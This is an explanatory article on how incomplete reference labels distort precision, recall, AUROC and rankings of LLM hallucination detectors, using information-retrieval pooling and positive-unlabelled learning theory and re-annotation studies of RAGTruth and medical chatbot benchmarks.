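# Evaluating hallucination detectors when reference judgments are incomplete

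## How hallucination detectors are scored and where the labels come from

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the documents the model was given. A hallucination detector marks generated text, or parts of it, as hallucinated. Developers use detectors to hold back doubtful answers and to check systems that answer from a set of documents.

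Researchers score a detector by running it on text already labeled for hallucinations and measuring how often it agrees with the labels. They treat these reference labels as correct, so the score depends on the labels as much as on the detector. Reference labels are often incomplete because the people who made them overlooked errors, checked only the passages an earlier system had flagged, or left the work to another program. Information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, has dealt with a similar problem since the early 1990s, when its test collections grew too large for anyone to read in full.

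### Unsupported and untrue

Faithfulness is whether a given source supports a statement, and factual correctness is whether the statement is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A model's summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine would contradict the article and also be false. A summary might instead get the approval right but add that Merck makes the vaccine, which the article never mentions. That addition is true but unfaithful. If the article had misprinted the year as 2009, a summary that copied the misprint would be faithful but factually wrong.

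The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls these cases "intrinsic" when the output contradicts the source and "extrinsic" when it adds something that nobody can verify against the source. Some researchers go further and exclude factuality from the definition of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues that judging factuality requires an outside source of truth, whereas comparing the output with the evidence the model should have used is enough to determine whether it hallucinated.

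*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two criteria as rules for question answering. Let R be the set of reference answers for a question. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that R does not support. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination if R contradicts one of its claims, or if one of its specific, checkable claims is untrue. The rules agree on a correct answer with no added detail, a correct answer with a false detail, and a wrong answer. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that R lacks. If R contains only "2019", the remark about Merck is a hallucination under the first rule but not under the second.

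### Units, metrics and what a score describes

Benchmarks also differ in how much text one label covers. Some attach a single label to the whole response. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) splits chatbot answers to medical questions at the line breaks, producing 4,377 sections, about eight per answer. Claim-level benchmarks first split the text into separately verifiable statements, so their scores depend partly on how they split it. Span-level benchmarks, such as the widely used RAGTruth, mark the exact words that are wrong.

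Labels for small units of text, such as sentences, can be converted fairly easily into labels for whole responses. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) labelled individual sentences and then gave each response the strictest label any of its sentences received. Converting a response's label into sentence labels requires a further step to locate the error. A reader's overall rating is also no substitute for checking each section. Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated both whole answers and sections, and most of the longer answers with the highest possible average rating contained at least one section with an error.

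Whatever the unit, "hallucinated" is normally the positive class, the class the detector has to find. Precision is the share of flagged items that are labelled as hallucinated in the reference data. Recall is the share of labelled hallucinations that the detector flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are labelled as hallucinations, and a detector flags 80 claims, 60 of which have that label. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 about 0.67. Its accuracy, the share of all claims on which its output matches the labels, is 0.94, only slightly better than the 0.90 that a detector would get by flagging nothing.

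Real detectors can be far more lopsided. Chen and colleagues ran one version of SelfCheckGPT, which has the model answer several times and looks for disagreement, on questions from RAGTruth. It flagged most of the answers, which gave it a recall of 0.94 but a precision of 0.21.

Many detectors give each item a number instead of a yes or no, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC as its main metric to compare 16 detectors on 17 datasets.

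All of these metrics measure agreement with the labels. If a real hallucination is labeled as clean, a detector's correct flag counts as a false alarm.

In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks are built, Belikova and Rykov (2026) state that a score describes a detector together with a benchmark. They write the score as S(d; B), the average value of the metric over the items of benchmark B after detector d's output is converted to the format B requires. B includes the choice of texts, how the hallucinations got into them, the unit (such as a word or sentence), the possible labels, the rule annotators followed and the metric. Changing any of these can change the score even if the detector stays the same. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

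Their experiment with human annotators shows the same effect on real data. They took 154 English texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated spans, held out one annotator at a time, and scored that person's spans as if a detector had produced them. F1 for exactly matching spans averaged 0.29 when the reference was the characters that a majority of the other annotators had marked, but 0.07 when it was everything that any of them had marked. Belikova and Rykov's own metric, which gives full credit to a span that lies inside a reference span, rose from 0.41 to 0.75 under the same change. Their tests also show a weakness in this metric, since marking one character inside each reference span earns a perfect score. The annotators' markings were identical throughout, but the broader reference raised or lowered their scores depending on the metric.

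### Where reference labels come from

The simplest way to get labels is to have one person read the text once and mark the errors. According to Cecil and Freedman, two medical benchmarks, MedExpert and MedVAL, rely mostly on this method and use more than one reader for only a small portion. A single reader is not very reliable, even with training. Chen and colleagues found that their annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate where two of them agreed. For the first part of their benchmark, TRIVIA+, they therefore started with two annotators per sentence and added a third and fourth, then a fifth and sixth, when the votes were not decisive.

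Other benchmark builders plant errors themselves, by prompting an LLM to write a wrong answer or by replacing words in existing text, and label each example by whether they planted an error. Chen and colleagues point out that these labels can be wrong, because the LLM may not produce the error it was asked for and the supposedly clean examples may contain hallucinations that nobody planted. In *HAD* (2025), two people checked 1,240 items with planted errors, and only 66% passed. Items could also fail for containing the wrong type of error, so the share with no real error must be smaller than the remaining 34%. Planted errors are also easy to spot. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained on labelled examples reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark of prompted errors, but 0.67 and 0.66 on two benchmarks of naturally occurring errors.

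Labels are cheaper to get for question-answering datasets, since each question already comes with a short correct answer. Researchers have a model answer the questions and label each response by its similarity to the correct answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Valjakka and colleagues found that some papers count an answer as correct above a ROUGE-L of 0.3 and others only above 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.4 would be labeled correct in some papers and a hallucination in others.

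Labels increasingly come from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to label text as correct or hallucinated. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini receives the task, the reference answers and the response, and labels the response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Li and colleagues drop the abstentions and score every detector on the remaining responses. Like labels from ROUGE-L, these labels are system-derived, meaning that no human judged the item. They make a benchmark of 17 datasets affordable, but on TRIVIA+, the labels from a leading commercial LLM agreed with the human ones only 74.9% of the time.

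Adjudication combines several of these sources. Cecil and Freedman first had annotators read every section, then ran GPT-5 as a judge on the same text. Medical experts and, separately, fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections. In 402 of these, the annotators had disagreed with one another, and in another 389, only the LLM judge had found an error. Most of the rest were sections where the researchers had tried to induce an error and nobody had reported one. The annotators and the judge supplied candidate errors, and the adjudicators decided which were real, an arrangement Cecil and Freedman compare to the one search-engine researchers use.

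### Pooling in search-engine evaluation

That arrangement grew out of tests in the 1960s at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues compared ways to index documents. Their method survives in the Cranfield-style test collection, which Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, describes as having three parts: a set of documents, a set of information needs called topics, and relevance judgments that record which documents belong to which topic. A search system ranks the documents for each topic, and researchers score the ranking against the judgments. The original collection had 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Collections of that size could be judged completely, and the first ones were, according to Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*.

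In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation in which research groups run their systems on the same documents and topics. Its standard collections have 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would take at least 40 million decisions. Judging a random sample does not help, because relevant documents are so rare. If 100 documents in a million are relevant to a topic, a random sample of 1,000 will contain an average of 0.1 relevant documents.

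TREC selects documents for judging by pooling. For each topic, the organisers merge the top-ranked documents from each participating system (usually 100 per system), and a human judge reads only the documents in this pool. Documents the judge did not read "are assumed to be irrelevant" (TREC's *Data*, 2000). Pool depth varies with the budget. The collections behind *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) used between 20 and 100 documents per system run, while the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes pools built from the top three documents of each retrieval run and up to three cited documents for each sentence of a generated report. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) tested having humans judge each system's top three documents and an LLM label the rest of the pool, down to rank ten.

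Pools miss relevant documents, sometimes many, but pooling can still work because its purpose is to compare systems. NIST explains in a set of slides that scores in the Cranfield tradition are relative, and that differences in the judgments matter only if they change how systems compare. Buckley and colleagues write that pooling does need the relevant documents it finds to be an unbiased sample with respect to different retrieval approaches. A collection that meets this condition is reusable, meaning that it also fairly scores systems that contributed nothing to the pool.

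### From documents to claims

The correspondence with hallucination detection is close enough to set out side by side.

| Search-engine evaluation | Hallucination detection |
|---|---|
| A document | A claim, section or span |
| A system retrieves it | A detector or annotator flags it |
| A judge finds it relevant | An adjudicator confirms a hallucination |
| Nobody judges it, so it counts as not relevant | Nobody adjudicates it, so it counts as clean |

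TREC has itself moved towards the right-hand column. In its 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation, a model writes an answer from documents that a search system fetches. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the track included a faithfulness judgment, which checked each sentence of the answer against the document it cites.

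Detection labels and retrieval judgments are incomplete for different reasons. A document in a TREC collection is unjudged because no judge opened it. A benchmark's responses, by contrast, are few enough for people to read in full, and usually somebody has. The gaps in detection labels come mainly from annotators who read an error without noticing it. Cecil and Freedman's annotators went through every section, yet an individual annotator flagged only about a fifth of the errors in the final, adjudicated labels. A larger annotation budget spent in the same way may therefore fill few of these gaps, whereas in retrieval it would allow a deeper pool.

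Hallucinations are also less rare than relevant documents are in retrieval, which makes them easier to sample. Valjakka and colleagues' human labels mark 38% to 51% of answers as hallucinated, depending on which of three small models wrote them. A random sample of a hundred such answers would contain dozens of hallucinations, so the objection to random sampling in retrieval mostly doesn't apply here, at least for whole answers. Absolute numbers also matter more in detection than in retrieval. Someone who wants to use a detector as a safeguard on medical answers has to know how many errors it will miss, and can't learn that from a ranking of detectors.

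Labels made in these ways can have several faults. The most direct is the missed error, a real hallucination that the reference labels record as clean. Cecil and Freedman's LLM judge had a precision of 2% against labels built only from sections on which the first annotators all agreed, and 90% after medical experts had adjudicated the disputed sections. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the judge itself had flagged much of what the experts reviewed.

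A separate problem affects novel detectors, meaning those that did not contribute to the pool. They may correctly flag errors that no adjudicator saw, and these flags count against them. Retrieval researchers call this disadvantage pool bias. New, unadjudicated runs of the same LLM judge scored lower on both precision and recall than the run that had contributed to the pool.

Labels can also be complete and still measure the wrong thing. If a benchmark is meant to test factual correctness but its labels come from comparing responses with a short reference answer, the true remark about Merck is labeled a hallucination, and searching for more missed errors won't correct that label.

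Finally, labels can contain the same mistakes that a detector makes. One detector that Chen and colleagues tested was an LLM judge with three examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.69 on human labels and 0.93 on labels that an LLM had produced from the same prompt without the examples. Errors missed by the labelers tend to lower a good detector's measured precision, whereas shared mistakes count as successes. The same detector can therefore look worse or better than it is, depending on who or what made the labels.

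## How missed hallucinations change precision, recall and rankings

Suppose a chatbot has written 1,000 sections of text, and 100 of them contain a real error. Annotators read all 1,000 but mark only 20 of the errors, and they mark no clean section by mistake. The reference labels therefore wrongly list 80 sections as clean. The label frequency c, the share of real errors that annotators mark, is 0.2. These numbers are invented, but 0.2 is close to the share that an individual annotator found in Cecil and Freedman's study.

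Detector A flags 80 sections, of which 70 contain a real error and 10 are clean. It catches 70% of all errors, and because its detections are independent of the annotators', it also catches 70% of the marked errors (14 of 20). Detector B flags 20 sections, of which 18 contain marked errors and 2 are clean, so it finds no errors that the annotators missed.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
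| A, measured | 14/80 = 17.5% | 14/20 = 70% | 0.28 |
| A, true | 70/80 = 87.5% | 70/100 = 70% | 0.78 |
| B, measured | 18/20 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% | 0.90 |
| B, true | 18/20 = 90% | 18/100 = 18% | 0.30 |

A finds almost four times as many errors as B at nearly the same precision, but B looks far better when both are measured against the labels. Accuracy is just as misleading. A's output differs from the labels on 72 sections, so its accuracy is 92.8%, while a detector that flagged nothing would get 98%. With complete labels, A would get 96% and the detector that flags nothing would get 90%.

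Real detectors can have profiles like these. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 408 RAGTruth answers in which annotators had found many more hallucinations on a second review. Their own detector, also called RT4CHART, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.72. LettuceDetect, which marks suspect words, had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.23.

### Why precision and recall behave differently

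Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled data, where some positive items are labelled and every other item could be positive or negative. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but can't show that a patient has no others. Most methods in the field assume that labels are "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive item has the same chance c of being labelled. For hallucinations, this would mean that annotators were as likely to miss a glaring error as a subtle one. Below, "random" gaps are those that fit this assumption, and "systematic" gaps are all others.

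The effect on any detector depends on how far its finds overlap with the annotators'. Let k be the share of the detector's real finds that the annotators also marked. For A, k is 14/70, or 0.2. For B it is 18/18, or 1. As long as the annotators mark no clean sections,

measured precision = k × true precision

measured recall = (k/c) × true recall.

The precision rule holds because only a fraction k of the detector's correct flags are marked as errors in the labels. For recall, suppose there are N real errors and the detector's true recall is R. The detector finds RN errors, of which kRN are marked. The labels contain cN errors in total, so the measured recall is kRN/(cN), or (k/c) × R.

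With random gaps, k equals c for every detector, apart from chance variation. Measured precision is then c times true precision, and recall is unbiased. A's precision, for example, falls from 87.5% to a fifth of that, 17.5%, while its recall stays at 70%. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) also conclude, in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, that recall can be estimated directly from the labelled positives, but precision can't be estimated without knowing how common positives really are. Dividing measured precision by a good estimate of c would give an estimate of true precision.

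An unbiased recall estimate can still be imprecise. A's 70% rests on 20 marked errors instead of 100, which raises its standard error from under 5 percentage points to about 10. In Cecil and Freedman's data, only six of the sections on which all the first annotators agreed had an error label. Their LLM judge found five of the six, a recall of 83% with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 100%. The judge's F1 on those labels was 0.04, compared with 0.80 after medical experts adjudicated the disputed sections and 0.85 after fact-checkers did. Labels are rarely as sparse as that first set, which leaves out every section on which the annotators disagreed.

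Measured recall is too high when the detector and the annotators find the same easy errors, because k is then larger than c. B's k is five times c, so its measured recall is five times its true recall. A detector that is good at catching errors people overlook scores lower on both precision and recall. If the annotators had marked only 7 of the 70 errors A found, A's measured precision would be 8.75% and its measured recall 35%, even though it found just as many errors.

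Since k can't exceed 1, missed errors never raise measured precision. So if the annotators' marks are correct, we can trust a high measured precision, such as B's, but not a high measured recall.

B ranks ahead of A because the errors it found overlap with those the annotators marked. If the 18 errors B found were a random sample of all errors, the annotators would have marked between three and four of them on average. B's measured precision and recall would then both be about 18%, giving an F1 of 0.18, below A's 0.28.

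Random gaps can still reverse other F1 rankings, because they lower measured precision but not recall. In a dataset with 100 real errors, a detector that flags 45 of them and 5 clean sections has a true F1 score of 0.60, while one that flags 80 errors and 60 clean sections scores 0.67. If the annotators marked only a random fifth of the errors, the scores would be about 0.26 and 0.20. Incomplete labels thus favour cautious detectors under F1, even when annotators miss errors at random.

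### AUROC when the gaps are random

AUROC is less sensitive to missed errors. With incomplete labels, it compares marked items with unmarked ones rather than hallucinated items with clean ones. Let b be the share of unmarked items that are really errors. In a random pair, the unmarked item is clean with probability 1 − b, and the detector then ranks the pair correctly with probability equal to its true AUROC. With probability b, both items are errors, and if the labels missed errors at random, the marked item scores higher half the time.

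Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general result, which also allows for clean items that annotators marked by mistake. If a is the share of marked items that are clean, and the wrong labels are random within each class, then

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2.

In the running example, a is 0 and b is 80/980, or about 0.08. This moves every AUROC score towards 0.5, the value for random guessing, so a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes about 0.87 and a perfect detector would score 0.96.

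How much AUROC changes depends on how common hallucinations are. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of positives among unlabelled items, b, as (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ), where π is the true share of positives among all items and c is the share of positives that are labelled. With π at 0.1 and c at 0.2, b is again 0.08. If half the items were hallucinations, as in some of Valjakka and colleagues' question-answering data, and annotators still marked a fifth of them, b would be 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.72.

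False marks do more damage than missed errors when marks are scarce. Suppose the annotators in the example had also marked five clean sections by mistake. Then a would be 5/25, or 0.2, and the measured AUROC would fall from 0.87 to 0.79. The five false marks would lower the AUROC more than the 80 missed errors did, because they would make up a fifth of the marked sections.

The formula has the same a and b for every detector, so as long as a + b is below 1, the detector with the higher true AUROC also has the higher measured AUROC. Wang and colleagues prove the same for AUROC computed with unlabelled items treated as negative. But their result is about expected values, and with only 20 marked errors, two similar detectors could easily swap ranks by chance. The measured differences between detectors are also smaller than the true ones, which makes them harder to detect.

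Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, seem to contradict this. They warn that treating unlabelled items as negative can lead researchers to pick the wrong model. In their example, two models have AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.732 if no unlabelled item is positive, but an estimated 0.755 and 0.747 if a tenth of them are, which reverses the order. Under the formula, with b at 0.1, measured values of 0.725 and 0.732 correspond to true values of 0.750 and 0.758, so the order stays the same. Random gaps alone can't produce the reversal, which probably comes from how they constructed or estimated the curves. Their broader warning is still right for F1, and for AUROC when the gaps are systematic.

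### When the gaps are systematic

People probably miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones. A wrong year in a sentence the reader can check at a glance is easier to notice than a slightly wrong dose in a long paragraph of sound advice. Bekker and Davis describe a similar assumption, under which positive items that look more like negative ones are less likely to be labeled. For instance, diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose.

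An extreme version of B shows how this can distort AUROC. Suppose the 20 marked errors are the obvious ones, and a detector gives them its 20 highest scores but orders the other 980 sections at random. Its measured AUROC is 1.0, but its true AUROC is 0.60, because it always ranks the 20 obvious errors above clean sections and does no better than chance on the other 80. A second detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 that is equally good at obvious and subtle errors would have a measured AUROC of 0.87, so the much weaker detector would rank first.

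Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, explain why the best detector is not guaranteed to have the highest AUROC on faulty labels. AUROC on correct labels is highest for a detector that ranks items by their probability of being an error, while AUROC on faulty labels is highest for one that ranks them by their probability of being marked as an error. These rankings can differ if the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item.

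They also identify conditions under which the two orders agree. Roughly, wrong labels have to be most common among the most ambiguous items and become rarer as items get clearer, with a further restriction on how the two kinds of labelling mistake differ. This plausibly describes careful human annotators. But the result only ensures that the best possible detector would still come first. Among real, imperfect detectors, one that misses the same hallucinations as the annotators can still rank above a better one.

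An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that random and systematic labeling mistakes affect detectors' scores differently. They replaced 15% of their benchmark's labels with wrong ones and compared the scores before and after. Flipping labels at random made the detectors look worse than they were, because many of the flips fell on easy items that the detectors had classified correctly. Wrong labels taken from an LLM or from dissenting annotators, which depended on the item, did not have this effect. The experiment covered wrong labels in both directions, so it doesn't directly test missed errors, but it suggests that deleting or flipping labels at random poorly simulates human annotation mistakes.

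### Estimated hallucination rates

Developers also use reference labels to estimate how often a model hallucinates. If annotators never mark a clean section as hallucinated, the estimated rate is c times the true one, or 2% instead of 10% in the example. When Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth's evaluation set, they found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels.

Evaluators can't detect the problem from the labels alone. As Bekker and Davis explain, a low share of labelled items could mean that positives are rare or that most of them have no label. The annotators in the example produce a 2% rate when 100 sections have errors, but complete labels would give the same rate if only 20 did.

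Estimated hallucination rates can be compared between models only if c, the share of errors that annotators mark, is about the same for each. Suppose one chatbot makes errors in 10% of sections, but they are subtle, so annotators mark a fifth of them. Another makes errors in 6% of sections, but they are obvious, so annotators mark half. The estimated rates are 2% and 3%, so the chatbot with more errors looks more reliable. Similarly, a model trained to write more convincingly could appear to hallucinate less without making fewer errors.

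Missed hallucinations also distort estimates of the errors left after a detector has run, making B look better than A on this measure when it is worse. If a developer removes every section A flags, 920 sections are left. Of these, 6 (0.7%) are labeled as containing an error, but 30 (3.3%) actually contain one. If the developer uses B instead, 980 sections are left, of which 2 (0.2%) are labeled as containing an error and 82 (8.4%) actually contain one.

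### Choosing a threshold

Suppose A's 80 flags come from a strict threshold, and a looser one would flag 90 real errors and 30 clean sections. The looser threshold has a true F1 of 0.82, against 0.78 for the strict one. If only a random fifth of the errors are marked, the measured F1 is 0.26 for the looser threshold and 0.28 for the strict one. A developer who chose the threshold by measured F1 would keep the strict one and leave 30 errors unflagged instead of 10.

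Balanced error avoids this problem when the gaps are random. It is the average of two rates, the share of clean items that the detector flags and the share of errors that it misses. Menon and colleagues (2015) show that measured balanced error is a straight-line function of true balanced error, as with AUROC. In the example, the strict and loose thresholds have true balanced errors of 0.16 and 0.07 and measured ones of 0.18 and 0.10, so the looser threshold has the lower error either way. Menon and colleagues also prove that, among measures that weight these two rates, only balanced error and its multiples have this property for every combination of a and b.

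Probabilities learned from incomplete labels also need a different threshold. A detector trained on such labels estimates how likely a section is to be marked as an error. If errors are missed at random, this is c times the probability that the section contains an error. In the example, where c is 0.2, a section that is 50% likely to contain an error would get 0.1, and one that certainly contains an error would get 0.2. A perfectly trained detector would therefore never flag anything at the usual threshold of 0.5.

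Some developers instead set a minimum precision or recall. If annotators miss errors at random, measured precision can't exceed c, apart from chance variation, so A couldn't meet even a 50% precision requirement at any threshold. A recall requirement works in that case, but it fails badly if the detector finds the same errors as the annotators. A team that required 90% recall on these labels would reject A at its strict threshold and accept B, which misses 82 of the 100 errors.

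## How many hallucinations human annotators miss

Researchers estimate the label frequency c, the share of errors that the first annotators found, by having more people read the same text again, with more time or with an LLM pointing out possible errors. Because the second reading also misses errors, comparing the two readings gives an upper limit on c, provided the marks from both are correct.

### RAGTruth on a second reading

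*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six LLMs, which answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and wrote overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from business records and customer reviews. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related subject. They saw the source and all six responses on one page and marked the spans they judged to be hallucinated. Two people labelled every response independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. The final labels mark 14,289 spans as hallucinated, and 43% of responses have at least one.

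RAGTruth was checked more than most medical benchmarks are, but later annotators still found many more errors. For Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus* (usually written RAGTruth++), two annotators independently reviewed 408 of RAGTruth's question-answering and summarisation responses. Yu and colleagues report that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. If all the new marks are right, the original annotators had found about a tenth of the spans.

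The same fraction probably doesn't hold for all of RAGTruth. The 408 responses originally had about 0.21 marked spans each, about half the average of 0.43 for questions and summaries in the whole dataset. Either these responses contained unusually few hallucinations or their annotators marked unusually few of them. If the annotators marked too few, a tenfold rise would overstate how many hallucinations were missed in the rest of the dataset.

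Yu and colleagues' own dataset, RAGTruth-Enhance, has broader coverage, with 2,675 responses from RAGTruth's evaluation split, including the business overviews. An LLM selected 1,546 of these for two of the researchers to review. The revised labels have 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans as the originals, in addition to the 1.68-fold rise in hallucination cases. The reviewers marked hallucinations in 676 responses, a quarter of the split, that had none in the original labels. Based on these figures, the original annotators caught at most about 60% of the hallucinated responses and a third of the hallucinated spans.

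The business overviews may partly explain why this rise is so much smaller than the one in RAGTruth++. Across the whole dataset, 69% of them already had a marked hallucination, compared with about 30% of the answers and summaries, so a smaller share of them could become new cases.

### Oversight, finer splitting or a stricter standard

A higher span count doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because one annotator might mark a faulty sentence as a single span while another marks three wrong details in it separately. But splitting can't explain the 676 responses that previously had no marks, so the rise in hallucinated responses is a safer measure of what annotators missed than the rise in spans. The number of spans per hallucinated response also rose by a factor of about 1.8, which could reflect further errors in responses that already had one, finer splitting, or both. Yu and colleagues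 give only span counts for RAGTruth++, so splitting could account for much of the tenfold rise.

A stricter definition is harder to rule out. Niu and colleagues' written rules were already strict and left little room for one. Their annotators were supposed to mark details missing from the source even if they might be true, such as the name of a local official, and inferences that went slightly beyond the source. But the second group may have applied similar rules more strictly.

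The kinds of error that Yu and colleagues added help separate the two explanations. Of the 3,540 new spans, 25% were mistakes in numbers or logic. In one example, the illness in the source had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another 8% came from the model's prior knowledge overriding the source, as when a plaintiff called Joe Doe became John Doe. Anyone who compared these passages with the source would probably agree they are wrong, so roughly a third of the new spans look like plain oversight.

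More than half of the new spans are less clear-cut. Unsupported generalisations made up 39%, and inferences stated as fact made up 18%. For instance, one source described Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the model called it a "common route". Careful annotators could disagree about whether that is a hallucination or an acceptable paraphrase. The original annotators surely overlooked some of these spans, but they may have read and accepted others.

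The missed spans also change how to read the first detector scores on RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to point out hallucinated text and concluded that it often flagged clean text, because only 18.4% of the characters it flagged were hallucinated according to their labels. If the original annotators had marked a random third of the hallucinated text, GPT-4-turbo's true precision would have been around 55%. It would still have flagged a lot of clean text, but far less than Niu and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough because the annotators probably didn't miss text at random, and the figure of one third counts spans instead of characters.

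### Medical answers

Cecil and Freedman measured how much individual annotators miss. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, has 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They prompted GPT-4.1 to insert a factual error into 140 of them. The 20 first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical careers, and AI researchers. In each section, they marked factual errors and misstatements of certainty, risk or urgency. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one outside source for each response, while the medical professionals could rely on what they knew.

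GPT-5 then checked the same sections, using a prompt which said that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. Even so, its reports accounted for almost half of the 834 sections that went to adjudication.

The adjudicators were 21 medical experts, recruited as general practitioners, and 156 fact-checkers. The experts judged each section from their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to search for evidence in trusted sources. Both groups saw the comments that annotators or GPT-5 had written about possible errors, but weren't told which came from GPT-5. The experts found an error in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

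Cecil and Freedman combined these decisions with the sections on which the first-pass annotators had agreed and scored everyone against the result.

| | Recall, expert labels | Precision, expert labels | Recall, fact-checker labels | Precision, fact-checker labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-pass annotators | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% | 35% | 75% |
| Students | 22% | 89% | 23% | 80% |
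| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Annotators working alone found about a fifth of the errors, though most of what they marked was right. The medical professionals had the lowest recall, perhaps because they didn't have to look anything up. But the groups read different sections, which the researchers hadn't assigned at random, so the differences between the groups are less reliable than the overall result.

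GPT-5 found far more errors than any group of annotators, although it missed some that they caught. Its recall, like its precision, is somewhat inflated because the adjudicators saw sections selected partly based on its flags.

A single annotator's true recall could be lower than a fifth, because adjudicators generally didn't review sections where neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had found a problem. Any errors in those sections are still labeled as clean text.

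It could also be higher because the medical experts who adjudicated used a broader definition of an error. First-pass annotators were told they didn't have to verify references, while the experts were told that an incorrect or nonexistent publication could count as a minor inaccuracy. The experts also saw comments about missing information, which first-pass annotators didn't have to mark. Of the sections where the experts found an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information.

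To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose we removed all sections with either kind of comment, which account for at most 43% of the errors, and assumed that the annotators had missed all of those errors. Their recall would rise from 21% to about 37%, so they would still have missed more than 60% of the remaining errors. This assumption is extreme, because many of these sections also had other errors and annotators did sometimes report bad references.

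The comments may also have persuaded some adjudicators to see errors that weren't there. The medical experts reported an error in 65% of their judgments before considering the comments, and in another 20% afterwards. Some of the added errors came from experts who had first said they needed to do research. In 8% of judgments, an expert changed from "no error" to an error, usually a minor one, after reading the comments. Most of the errors therefore don't depend on the comments, although the experts knew from the start that some earlier reviewers had objected to the sections.

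Not all of the missed errors were trivial. In 35% of their initial judgments, the experts reported an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. Nearly all of these errors had been missed by at least one annotator or by GPT-5.

Cecil and Freedman then tried the same method on MedExpert, whose chatbot answers concern pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and MedExpert's annotators had left unmarked, and they upheld 51 of the flags (78%). One upheld error was a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around the fetus. This error could harm a patient who believed it. Another error, about the use of stirrups during the same procedure, has little bearing on anyone's health.

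MedExpert may have been meant to cover only errors that could cause clinical harm, while the experts used a broader definition, so Cecil and Freedman caution against treating their results as an audit of MedExpert. The 51 upheld flags show that its labels are incomplete for someone who wants to detect every factual error, but not how often its annotators broke their own rules.

The experts also reviewed 59 sections that had an error label in MedExpert but in which GPT-5 had found no error. They agreed with the label in 32 sections and saw no error in the other 27. Correcting the labels to match the experts' judgments would therefore mean removing some error labels as well as adding others.

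### Benchmarks with errors in both directions

Wrong labels are also common in benchmarks that pair a single statement or short text with a source. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs relabel 160 texts from each of four faithfulness datasets. Where the LLMs' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the text without seeing either label. They found the original label wrong for 21% of the dialogue texts, 17% of the summaries, 8% of the fact-checking claims and 6% of the paraphrases. These figures are probably underestimates, since nobody rechecked the texts on which the LLMs and the original label agreed.

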